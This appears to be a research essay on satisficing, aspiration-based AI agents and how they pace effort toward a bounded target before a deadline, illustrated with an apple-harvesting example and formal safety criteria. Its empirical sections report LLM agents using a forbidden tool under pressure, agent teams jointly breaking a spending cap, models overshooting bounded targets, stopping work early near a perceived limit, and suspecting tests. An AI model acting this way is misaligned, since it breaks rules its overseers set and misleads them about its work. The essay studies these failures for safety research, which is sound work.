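The simplest version had a dial between minimising (0) and maximising (1), which the agent applied at every step. The average return rose in proportion to the dial in bandit problems, but not in other tasks. For example, an agent with the dial at one half might walk to the orchard half of the time and, once there, harvest three of the six available apples. It would average 1.5 apples, a quarter of the maximum. A designer who wants a particular total would have to find the right setting for each task by experiment.

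The project then gave the agent a target to carry from step to step. Simply subtracting each harvest from the target can fail when harvests are unpredictable. For example, the target might be ten apples on average, with a first harvest that is equally likely to bring one apple or fifteen. After one apple the agent can pick nine more, but after fifteen it can't give any back, so it averages 12.5. If the agent instead rescales the target, as in the aspiration algorithm, it stops at a total of five when the first harvest brings one apple, which lowers the average to ten.

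In the experiments, however, subtraction was more stable than rescaling. Ordinary Q-learning only has to identify the best action, whereas rescaling needs accurate estimates of the largest and smallest returns within reach. Early in training these estimates were too low, so the target seemed harder to reach than it was and the agent took maximising actions. Results were promising in the bandit problems but weak in more complex tasks. Rescaling caught up with subtraction in the bandit problem and a boat race when the agent learned the two values separately and trained for much longer, but the agent still did poorly in a simple grid world. The aspiration algorithm avoids this difficulty because its world model gives both values exactly.

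### Knowing how much time is left

An agent with twelve apples left to harvest should pick two today if six days remain, and six if only two remain. If it can't observe the remaining time, it has to act the same way in both cases. If every week is alike, with a target of fourteen apples, it can learn to pick two a day, but after one lost day it would continue at two and finish with twelve. It could also pick a fixed share of the remaining apples each day. To have only one apple left after a week, it would need to pick about 31% a day, which means 4.4 apples on the first day and less than half an apple on the last. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Pardo and colleagues, therefore recommends including the remaining time in the agent's input when a task has a fixed time limit.

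Language models have no built-in clock. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested how much this matters in simulated job negotiations. Two copies of a model had four, five or six minutes to agree on salary, holidays and other terms, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also showed the seconds remaining. The agents made about equally generous offers in both cases, but accepted offers far more often with the countdown.

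The same model closed at least 98% of deals when the limit was set at between five and nine messages instead of a number of seconds. So it could negotiate well enough and work with a limit it could count. A deadline in days or steps, like the apple agent's, may therefore be easier for a language model than one in minutes.

Sehgal and colleagues also told some models to track the time themselves. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, out of 300 for each figure.

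| Model | Limit stated once | Model told to track time itself | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The countdown helped all three, while the instruction to track time helped two and had no effect on the third. The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of ten model configurations. Some of the others rarely reached a deal, so their results provide little evidence about time.

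A vague reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching worked even better for GPT-5.1-chat-latest than the countdown. This suggests that the model had trouble using the number of seconds left to make decisions, in addition to lacking that number when there was no countdown. But the reminder suits a task in which settling sooner is nearly always better. An agent with fourteen apples to spread over a week would get the same message on day 1 as on day 7, which might make it rush at the start.

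Reasoning also takes time. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-8B produced about 2,500 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per message and ran out of time after a few turns. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a similar result from Gaia2, a benchmark with a simulated clock, where agents did worse on time-sensitive tasks at higher reasoning effort. It also cites work by Wu and colleagues in which reasoning models under time pressure stopped reasoning and gave wrong answers.

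### Overshooting a bounded target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded goals over many steps. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and ran ten trials of 100 steps for each task. The models were given the full history of their actions and the results.

| Task | What the agent should do | What the models did |
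|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily and leave enough to regrow | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, GPT-4o mini too little |
| One level | Keep a quantity near its target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two levels | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both drove one quantity far above its target in some trials |
| Two totals | Divide ten units per step between two totals with diminishing returns | Both tended to put everything into one total |

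In the tasks with levels, the agent decides how much to consume at each step, and random changes push the level up or down. In one trial with two levels, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about forty steps. It then kept consuming for one level that was already too high, and that level ended 227 units above its target of 100. In another trial, it increased the amount it consumed by five almost every time, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99, when the level was almost 11,000 units above the target.

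Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that in many trials the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong, and that in some they succeeded throughout. They give no failure rates, so the paper shows that these failures occur but not how common they are.

They offer four possible explanations:

- The model continues patterns in its own recent actions instead of following the instructions.
- When unsure, it falls back on maximising.
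- Its training may have added up several goals in a way that makes it best to pursue only one.
- A long, repetitive task may shift the model's internal state and make its behaviour more erratic.

The experiment doesn't test the two explanations against each other, but the growing portions fit the first one better. Food was unlimited, so an agent trying to get as much as possible had no reason to start small and add five each time. GPT-4o mini also repeatedly cycled through harvesting two, three and four units in the first task, where nothing called for a cycle.

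The results are fairly reassuring for an agent with a single bounded target, because both models handled the task with one level. But that task is quite different from collecting fourteen apples, since the agent had to keep a level steady instead of building up a total, and its instructions never said when the episode would end. Although the researchers revised the paper in February 2026, the two models are now several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

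### Do agents know how much work is left?

An agent can pace itself only if it can reasonably estimate the remaining work. The number of tokens needed to fix a software bug is harder to estimate than the number of apples still missing. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues first had five models complete box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and warehouse management tasks without telling them to keep to a budget. They then replayed each recording and, at every turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to say that it could no longer succeed.

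In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models more often underestimated than overestimated what they still needed. In failed runs, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the budget. Being good at a task did not make a model much better at predicting how much of the budget it would use. On the research questions, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most correct answers, but its actual use fell within its predicted range only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

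Such optimism could cause delay even in an agent with no present bias. Suppose the apple agent always believes it has only two thirds as many apples left to harvest as it really does, and divides that number evenly over the remaining days. It harvests 1.33 apples on the first day and a little more each day after that, and on the last day it still has 4.2 to harvest. The students in Bisin and Hyndman's word-list experiment were similarly overconfident about finishing. But Lin and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results don't show whether the models would start late under an enforced limit.

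Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Using too little of a budget

Some agents leave most of their budget unused. *ReAct* is a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) limited how many times a ReAct agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro could use each of two tools, one for web search and one for browsing. The agent opened web pages less than once per ten questions, and raising the limit above 30 did not improve its accuracy beyond 30.7%. An agent that tracked its remaining budget used more of it and answered more questions correctly.

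Using more of the budget doesn't always help, though. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) compares an agent that follows a fixed rule for making queries with one that adjusts to the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps, much as the apple agent divides its remaining apples by the remaining days. On one benchmark, at the two largest budgets, the adjusting agent made about 21 and 15 more queries than the fixed one and did no better. On a second benchmark, it was slightly more accurate with almost no extra queries.

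The rule increases resource use whenever some budget is left over. This is right when the agent has to collect all fourteen apples, but a budget is only an upper limit, and an agent that paces itself to use all of it may waste resources.

### Hurrying near a perceived limit

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks may fill it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early when, by its own estimate, it was approaching this limit, which some developers call "context anxiety". Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't solve the problem, so the developers had to start a fresh agent each time, with written notes on the remaining work.

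Claude Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone and the restarts were no longer needed. These are engineers' observations without published figures, but they show that an agent's pacing can depend on a perceived limit that isn't real, and that this can change from one model to the next.

Anthropic now also lets developers show some of its models an explicit limit. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the model sees a running count of the tokens left for the whole task and uses it to pace itself. The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens similar tasks use without a budget and starting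 with an amount that would cover 99% of them, which leaves plenty of slack on almost every task.

An agent with a bounded target can fail in opposite ways, by stopping early or by rushing. If the apple agent decides on day 5 that its week is nearly over, it may hand over eight apples and report that it is done, or it may harvest six that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something like stopping early, which misses the target but involves no extreme action.

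### Does pressure lead to rule-breaking?

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models tasks and both a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions described the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and twelve messages of increasing pressure urged the agent to finish. Under time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. The other five kinds of pressure involved money, computing resources, the agent's own survival, greater power and weaker oversight.

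On average, the models used a forbidden tool in 18.6% of cases without pressure and 46.9% of cases under rising pressure. The rate rose from 2% to 11% for OpenAI's o3 and from 4% to 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the tool was off limits, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the difference.

The increase may not be due to pressure alone. An agent under pressure had up to 156 turns in which it could use the forbidden tool, compared with 12 without pressure, and it also saw the safe tool fail many more times. Some models broke the rule mostly in direct response to a pressure message (more than 90% of the time for GPT-4o), so the messages probably had some effect of their own. All six kinds of pressure raised rule-breaking, but the averages of 18.6% and 46.9% combine them, so the effect of the deadline can't be separated from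 the rest.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) separates some of these influences by giving models programming tasks they can't complete honestly, with no pressure, after repeated failures, or under a threat of shutdown. A fourth condition with a deadline would help show the effect of time pressure.

*EAIR* (2026) tested a numerical limit more directly by giving teams of AI agents a $40 spending cap while they handled customer service for a simulated quarter. Each agent could approve payments of up to $20 without asking. The teams exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these, several agents jointly exceeded it through payments that each was allowed to make. These joint overruns occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet performance targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that may well be due to chance. Even under mild pressure, the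 average team spent about $63. The limit on each payment didn't keep total spending under the cap, just as scoring each harvest separately doesn't produce a moderate total for the week.

In many real tasks, pressure comes from the situation rather than from messages. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents may put their goal ahead of safety rules when they meet obstacles during the work itself. A deadline could create such pressure if the safe method were too slow to finish in time. An experiment would need to leave a realistic amount of time, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. In *SCARCE* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 had to negotiate for computing time with exactly 0.0 seconds left before its deadline, and its private reasoning repeatedly raised the possibility that this was a test.

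### When do the extreme actions come?

Sehwag and colleagues recorded when each agent first used the forbidden tool. In the runs where this happened, it happened early, at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12 and after about three attempts with the safe tool. GPT-4o had the highest average level, at 5.8. This is only indirect evidence about pacing, because the agents didn't know how many messages would follow, and using a forbidden tool once is a different decision from choosing how much work to do each day.

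In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's trial with the growing portions, the largest portion came at step 99 of 100. The model had no information about when the trial would stop, so this timing doesn't show a rush to finish. If the trial had run for 200 steps, the portions would probably have kept growing.

None of these experiments gave a language model both a total to reach by a known deadline and a free choice of how much to do at each step. The negotiators had no quantity to spread over time, and the agents with token budgets didn't have to use all their tokens. The language models in the survival-bandit games knew how many rounds they had but had no target to reach.

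The apple task could serve as a simple test. A researcher would tell a model that it needs exactly fourteen apples in seven days, report each morning how many apples it has and how many days remain, and record each harvest. Repeating the test with thirty days would help distinguish an agent that keeps a steady pace from one that follows a one-step rule, because only the steady agent would take smaller harvests when given more time.

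## How can a safety criterion that looks ahead be defined and computed?

A farsighted criterion scores an action by what the agent will do afterwards. The designers of aspiration-based agents have proposed four such criteria, each with a recursion that the agent can solve backwards from the deadline. In the apple example, none of the four reliably ranks two apples a day above a last-minute rush, because none depends on the size of later actions. A criterion that adds up how extreme each later action will be does rank the even pace higher, and the agent can compute it with a similar recursion.

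### Four things an agent can look ahead at

The variance of the Total measures how widely the result is likely to scatter. An agent can't simply average the variances of the possible next states, because those states may also differ in how many apples to expect from them. Dima and colleagues therefore compute the expected square of the Total first. For a single quantity, their recursion is

$$M(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\delta^2+2\delta\,E(s')+M(s')\big],\qquad \mathrm{Var}(s,a)=M(s,a)-E(s,a)^2.$$

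Here $\delta$ is the Delta, $E(s')$ is the next aspiration, which is also the expected Total from there on, and $M(s')$ is the average of $M$ over the agent's next actions. In the shopping trip, an agent that reaches the market by public transport buys three apples with probability 3/4 and six otherwise, so the expected square of the number of apples is 15.75 once it arrives. It arrives with probability 2/3, so the expected square for the whole trip is 10.5. Subtracting the square of the expected Total, 2.5², leaves a variance of 4.25.

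Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the largest possible entropy of the sequence of future states, where entropy is a standard measure of unpredictability:

$$H(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[-\log P(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\big],\qquad H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}.$$

The first term covers randomness in the world, and the sum over actions covers what the agent could do. In a predictable world where different actions lead to different states, $e^{H(s)}$ is the number of paths the agent could take from $s$.

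Terminal state distance is the expected distance $d$ between the first and last states of the episode, so it penalises lasting changes. If the next state $s'$ is the last one, its contribution is $d(s',s_0)$. Otherwise the agent uses the average score of its own next actions:

$$D(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[D(s')\big],\qquad D(s')=\begin{cases}d(s',s_0)&\text{at the end,}\\ \mathbb E_{a'}\,D(s',a')&\text{before it.}\end{cases}$$

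The last criterion is the divergence from a default policy $\pi^0$, which the agent might have learned by watching people do similar tasks:

$$K(s,a)=\log\frac{\hat p}{\pi^0(a\mid s)}+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[K(s')\big].$$

$K(s')$ is again the average over the agent's next actions, and $\hat p$ stands for the probability that the agent will take $a$. The agent doesn't know this probability yet when it scores the action, so Dima and colleagues suggest a rough estimate, 1/3 when there is a single quantity.

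### The same score for every schedule

The table applies the four criteria to five policies for the apple week. SEA is the one-step score that penalises leaving much to do, and SED is the one that penalises a large harvest today. The default policy in the last column picks each of the thirteen actions with equal probability. The divergences use the policies' true probabilities.

| Policy | Variance | Disordering potential after day 1 | Terminal distance | Divergence from random default |
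|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss: +6 or −6 all week | 1,568 | 15.4 | 42 | 17.3 |
| A new coin toss each day | 224 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 13.5 |
| SEA: 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 14 | 18.0 |
| SED: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 0 | 15.4 | 14 | 18.0 |
| Two a day | 0 | 15.4 | 14 | 18.0 |

Variance and terminal distance rule out the two coin-tossing policies, but both are the same across the last three rows. Every fixed schedule that succeeds ends with exactly fourteen more apples, so its variance is zero and its distance is fourteen.

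Disordering potential is the same for all five policies, because whatever the agent does on day 1, it still has 13⁶ ways to spend the other six days. The criterion is meant for actions that change what the agent could do later. For example, if the agent could borrow a ladder that let it harvest or eat up to twelve apples a day, its disordering potential would rise from 15.4 to 19.3.

Minimising disordering potential can even cause procrastination. Suppose the agent starts with an empty store, so it can eat only what it has harvested. Every apple in the store adds to what it could do later, so the agent keeps the store as empty as it can for as long as it can, and harvests 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6 and 6.

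The divergence depends on the default. With a random default, the agent that tosses a coin every day scores best because it is the most random of the five. Suppose instead that the default agent idles on 90% of days and otherwise picks any other action with equal probability. A schedule with three working days then scores 14.8 and two apples a day scores 33.5, so the criterion favours bunching.

The default does help if it is the same every day and, like a bell curve, makes larger actions less and less likely. The negative logarithm of its probabilities is then a convex cost, so an even pace is best by Veinott's theorem. This holds even if the bell curve is centred on doing nothing. But a default learned from people who rush before deadlines would lead the agent to rush too.

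### Variance when harvests can fail

Variance does depend on timing once the world is uncertain, but the timing that minimizes it can differ from case to case. Suppose again that each harvest fails with probability 0.1. The aspiration algorithm doesn't make up for a failure by itself, because it sets the next aspiration from the feasibility interval of the next state, which is the same whether or not the harvest failed. Instead, the agent attempts slightly more than fourteen apples over the week, so that it gets fourteen on average.

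The variance of the Total is then 0.09 times the sum of the squared attempts, and the even pace is best. If the agent instead makes a new plan each morning and tries to recover what it lost, the safest choice is to start early:

| Schedule | Variance if the agent ignores failures | Variance if it makes up for them |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible at the start | 7.6 | 0.001 |
| Even pace | 3.1 | 0.7 |
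| As late as possible | 7.6 | 6.8 |

An agent that minimises variance and corrects for bad luck therefore front-loads its effort, harvesting six on the first day. This is sensible if the only aim is to hit the target, but it doesn't avoid extreme actions.

### Adding up extreme actions

Let $c(s,a)$ be a convex measure of how extreme an action is, such as SED. The expected sum of this measure over the rest of the episode is

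$$X(s,a,E_a)=c(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[X(s',E(s'))\big],\qquad X(s,E)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(s,E)}\big[X(s,a,E_a)\big],$$

with $X=0$ at the deadline. The score depends on the aspiration as well as the state, because an agent with twelve apples to go will act differently from one with two. It also depends on $\pi$, the policy that the agent will really follow.

The table shows how much this matters by giving the score of each possible harvest on day 1 under two assumptions about the rest of the week. The measure is the square of the daily harvest, and only whole apples are harvested.

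| Harvest on day 1 | Score if the rest is left as late as possible | Score if the rest is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 34 |
| 1 | 74 | 30 |
| 2 | 76 | **28** |
| 3 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | **68** | 34 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 |
| 6 | 76 | 48 |

The agent should harvest four apples today if it is going to procrastinate from tomorrow, but two if it will keep an even pace. So the agent needs to know its later policy to score today's actions, but it also needs the scores to choose that policy.

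One solution is to start with some policy, score every action under it, switch to the best actions and repeat. If the starting policy is to procrastinate, the first round gives 4, 2, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0 apples, which lowers the sum of squares from 76 to 42. For a seven-day week, this method finds the best policy in at most six rounds.

The agent can save time by computing the policy and the scores together, working backwards from the last day as with the cost-to-go. For each remaining target $R$, it scores every harvest $a$ by adding $a^2$ to the score already stored for $R-a$. It chooses a harvest by taking the lowest score or by drawing at random with lower scores more likely. It then stores the average score, weighted by the probability of choosing each harvest, and moves back another day.

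By the time the agent gets to day 1, the policy for the other six days is already fixed. Strict minimising results in two apples a day.

Dima and colleagues' main algorithm needs a change before it can do this. It draws a few candidate actions and only then works out how to mix them, so it never computes the probabilities of all the actions. Their supplement describes a version that does. It averages over the candidates first and solves only one problem. Solving a separate problem for each combination of candidates could mean up to 13³ = 2,197 problems for a single decision about apples. If the agent learns by trial and error instead of from a world model, it needs an additional round of learning for its own policy.

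### Treating the aspiration as part of the state

The apple agent needs scores for at most 343 combinations of day and remaining target, with thirteen actions each, far fewer than the 62.7 million possible schedules. But in general, an aspiration can be any number in the feasibility interval, such as the 3.75 apples in the shopping trip, and an agent can't store a score for every number.

The agent can store scores for a grid of values and interpolate between them. Interpolation is exact in the apple example. If the agent wants 3.5 apples on the last day but can only harvest whole ones, it has to choose between three and four with equal probability. The expected square is then 12.5, halfway between 9 and 16. With several quantities, the grid quickly becomes too large, so the agent would need an approximation such as a neural network.

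In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a similar variable to the state, a running total of past rewards that they call the stock. For the apples, the stock would start at −14, rise with every harvest, and reach zero when the agent hits its target. Adding the stock makes it possible to work backwards for many goals that ordinary planning can't handle. In the video game Pong, they trained a single agent to reach various specific scores within a range, using the initial stock to set the target score.

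The stock agrees with an aspiration only if the world is predictable, because it counts what the agent has actually received. An agent that aims to bring the stock to zero will therefore make up for a failed harvest.

### Limiting the largest action

A designer may care less about the sum than about the most extreme action, which is easy to cap with a fixed limit. If the limit is three apples a day, the agent drops all larger actions and recalculates its feasibility intervals. It then starts the week with a slack of 7 instead of 28, so it is more likely to miss the target if harvests fail.

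Minimizing the *expected* peak is harder, because the best action can depend on the past. Suppose the agent has two plans for the rest of the week. Under the first, the largest daily harvest is four apples. Under the second, it is either two or five, with equal probability, depending on the weather. The second plan has the lower expected peak, 3.5. But if the agent has already harvested four apples on one day, the expected peak for the whole week is 4 under the first plan and 4.5 under the second.

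*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) shows that the usual recursion fails for this reason: the expected peak at a state depends on more than the expected peaks of the states after it. The remedy is to add the highest value so far to the state. With $y$ as the largest action to date, the score becomes

$$P(s,E,y)=\mathbb E_{a,s'}\big[P(s',E(s'),\max(y,|a|))\big],$$

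and $P=y$ at the deadline. *To the Max* (2024) uses the same trick for agents that maximise the largest reward of an episode. For whole apples, $y$ has only seven possible values, so the table of scores becomes seven times as large.

The designer could avoid the extra variable by summing a high power of each action, which gives the largest actions most of the weight. But this approximation of the peak improves slowly as the power rises. For two apples a day, the 15th root of the sum of the 15th powers is 2.28 instead of 2. *Equivalent formulations of optimal control problems with maximum cost and applications* (2022) tried this on a problem where the lowest possible peak was between 0.1010 and 0.1015. With the 15th power, the peak was still quite far from the best value, and the paper concludes that the method isn't reliable in practice for such problems. In the apple example, any power above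 one leads to the even pace, so the square is the better choice.

### A minimum for the slack

A simpler method keeps the one-step score unchanged and stops the agent from using up its slack too quickly. We could require the slack at the end of each day to be at least $k$ apples for each remaining day, so the minimum shrinks to zero at the deadline. This is the same as requiring that the agent never needs to average more than $6-k$ apples a day for the rest of the week.

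The table shows what happens to an agent that minimises SED within this limit and so harvests as little as it can each day.

| Minimum slack per remaining day, $k$ | Harvest, days 1 to 7 | Largest harvest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 6 | 76 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 5 | 5 | 66 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 52 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 28 |
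| 4.5 | 5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 5 | 38.5 |

The best value is the initial slack divided by the number of days, 28/7 = 4. At this value, the agent uses up its slack at a constant rate. A stricter minimum forces a large harvest on the first day, and the agent can't meet a minimum above about 4.67.

With a fixed minimum, an agent that loses a day must catch up at once. After an idle day 1, it would have to harvest four apples on day 2. The agent can avoid this by recalculating the minimum from its current slack each morning. It would then harvest 2.33 apples a day for the rest of the week. A designer who wants a buffer against failures can set the minimum slightly higher.

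This rule needs only the current slack and the number of days left, so it takes far less computation than a recursion. But it treats all days alike, so it would not account for the orchard being closed on Thursday unless the feasibility intervals reflected the closure.

### Plans the agent won't want to change later

When the objective is a sum of daily terms, the plan that looks best on Monday still looks best on Thursday. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) explains that this follows from Bellman's principle, which often fails when the objective doesn't split into a separate part for each step. Variance is the standard example of an objective that doesn't split this way.

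Suppose the agent has eleven of its fourteen apples on the last morning, and there is a 50% chance that a neighbour will bring four more before the agent acts. To keep the Total at exactly fourteen, the agent plans to harvest three apples if the neighbour doesn't come and to eat one if they do. But once the neighbour has come, nothing is uncertain, so the variance from then on is zero whether or not the agent eats the apple. If the agent recalculates the criterion at that point, it has no reason to follow its plan.

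The variance the agent calculates beforehand includes the uncertainty about the neighbour, but the variance it calculates later doesn't. *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) traces the problem to this difference. An investor can commit to the original plan or look for one that still seems right at each later date. In the paper's view, the choice is a matter of the investor's preferences.

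Sticking to the original plan can look strange. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) point out in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that someone who has had unexpectedly large gains may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small. This is less strange for an agent with a bounded target, which has no use for a surplus, but it may still be a bad idea if getting rid of the surplus requires an extreme action.

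Calculating a given policy's variance is also much easier than finding the policy with the lowest variance. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that if the goal is the average of some function of the final return, the usual backward recursion can optimise it exactly only if the function is linear or exponential. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves a given average return while keeping the variance within a given limit, though their algorithms are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers.

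Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, work around this by adding the running total to the state and guessing the average. They minimise the total's squared distance from that guess, then update the guess and repeat. This finds a good policy, though not always the best one. An agent with a fixed aspiration knows the average in advance, so it should be able to skip the guessing.

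If a designer still wants a criterion that changes over time, the agent can at least predict its later behavior. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits this idea to the economist Robert Strotz. The agent treats its future selves as other players and looks for a policy that none of them would want to abandon. In *Quantitative Convergence of Markov Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Controlled Diffusions* (2026), the agent works backward from the end, and each self chooses its best action given the rules already worked out for all later selves. The present-biased apple agent that foresees its own bias plans this way and sticks to its plan, but it still leaves 4.31 apples for the last day. Consistency over time therefore doesn't guarantee a good pace, and the sum of squares is attractive because it provides both.

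### Using up the leeway in a target range

When the aspiration is a range, such as 13 to 15 apples, the agent also has to decide when to use this leeway. Keeping the range wide leaves more options for later. Narrowing it now makes it easier for the agent to take the action it prefers today, because the average of its possible actions has more room for error.

Dima and colleagues suggest a "shrinking schedule". If $T$ steps remain and the task involves $d$ quantities, the agent scales the range in every direction by at most

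$$r_{\max}=\left(1-\frac1T\right)^{1/d}.$$

The exponent is needed because the volume of a $d$-dimensional set scales with the $d$th power of its width. At this maximum, the volume falls by the same amount at each step and reaches zero at the end. For the apples, the range starts at a width of 2 and shrinks to 1.71, 1.43, 1.14, 0.86, 0.57, 0.29 and 0.

The algorithm first draws an action freely. If this action would miss the range, the algorithm mixes it with a counteracting one, giving the free action as much probability as the range allows. Suppose that on day 7 the free action is to do nothing, but the agent needs about two more apples, and the counteracting action is to harvest six. The agent can idle with probability 2/3 if it needs exactly two apples, or 5/6 if anything from one to three will do. Under the schedule, the range is already so narrow by day 7 that the probability is 0.69.

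Using up the leeway evenly is therefore rather wasteful for the apple agent. At a steady pace, every action keeps the target within reach until the last few days, so narrowing the range earlier has no benefit. An even schedule makes more sense when the agent needs to compromise throughout the episode. Dima and colleagues illustrate this schedule with one run on a five-by-five grid, with two quantities and ten steps. The range shrank smoothly to an end point inside the original target. They do not compare the even schedule with others.

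The shrinking schedule also doesn't pace the work. An agent that minimises SED with a range of 13 to 15 apples still idles for four days, because it has plenty of slack however wide its range is. The minimum-slack rule regulates effort over time, much as this schedule regulates leeway.

### Should the agent take the lowest score?

Dima and colleagues, like Heitzig, recommend softmin selection instead of strict minimising, with $\beta$ setting how strongly the agent prefers low scores. They compare this to quantilizers, agents that choose at random among the top few per cent of actions instead of taking the best one.

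With one-step scores, this kind of randomising delayed the work. With the sum of squares, it mostly doesn't. With $n$ days left and $R$ apples to go, the score of harvesting $a$ and then keeping an even pace is

$$a^2+\frac{(R-a)^2}{n-1}=\frac{R^2}{n}+\frac{n}{n-1}\left(a-\frac Rn\right)^2.$$

The most likely harvest is therefore the even pace, $R/n$, and the agent is as likely to harvest more than this as less. If the agent can harvest fractions of an apple, has no daily limit and takes exactly what remains on the last day, it harvests two apples a day on average. The expected sum of the squared daily harvests is $28+3/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ this is 31, and each day's harvest has a standard deviation of about 0.65 apples.

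With whole apples and the usual limits, the agent is a little slow at the start. When its most likely action is a thousand times as likely as its least likely one, it harvests an average of 1.9 apples on day 1. Under the one-step rule that takes the larger of SEA and SED, the average was only about 0.3 at the same odds. At odds of ten to one, the agent averages 1.3 apples. It still sometimes harvests six apples on day 1, which the criterion was meant to prevent. The probability of this is 3% at odds of a thousand to one and 7% at ten to one.

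If only a few schedules have a hidden danger, a random choice will probably avoid them, while an agent that always picks the schedule with the lowest score might choose a dangerous one every week. But extreme actions are common among the adequate schedules, since 73% of those that end on fourteen apples include at least one harvest of six.

The even pace is best for every convex measure of extremity, so it doesn't exploit a quirk of one formula, as over-optimised behaviour typically does. It could still be harmful for a reason unrelated to the size of the actions.

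A designer can get some of both benefits by ruling out extreme actions and randomising among the rest. If the agent may harvest between zero and four apples a day, 8,135 whole-number schedules still total fourteen for the week. The agent can choose among them with equal probability, one day at a time, by weighting each possible harvest by the number of ways to reach fourteen from there. Each day's harvest then averages two apples.

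## When does spreading effort evenly fail to make an agent safer?

An even pace keeps every action small, which makes an agent safer only if the large actions are the dangerous ones. Harm can also depend on how much the agent does in total, how often it acts or how much control it gains. In those cases, an even pace may change nothing or make things worse.

### When is size a fair measure of harm?

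The agent might harvest six apples from a full tree without damage, while picking a single apple next to a nest could drive the birds away. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use a small grid world in which an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down leaves it in a corner for good, but after an equally large push to the right, the agent can still move it back.

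An agent can do harm even by standing still. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars learned to keep the average speed high by stopping on the on-ramps. This let the highway traffic flow freely but kept the drivers behind them from getting on.

Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation of such failures also suggests when size is a fair measure of risk. Average speed looks like a good goal because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic, but this link breaks down when an agent pushes average speed as high as it can. Likewise, if people normally pick a few apples a day, nobody knows what a harvest of sixty would do to the tree, so size is a useful warning sign. But if the gardener has always picked everything on one day a week, two apples a day is the untested pattern, and the designer should penalise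 distance from familiar behaviour instead of size.

An action's size is also a fair measure of its risk when all the actions are of the same kind and the world recovers between them. A well that refills overnight can supply a little water every day, but may run dry if the agent takes a week's worth at once.

### Harm in small pieces

A sum of squares can make a harmful act look better just because the agent divides it up. Suppose the agent can take apples from a neighbour's tree, and the harm is the number of apples the neighbour loses. Taking two apples a day for a week scores 28. Taking one a day for four weeks also scores 28 but does twice the harm, because the neighbour loses 28 apples instead of 14. In general, dividing an act of size $A$ into $k$ equal parts lowers the score from $A^2$ to $A^2/k$.

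This is a problem for side effects, which have no target, but not for the task, because the target fixes the total at fourteen.

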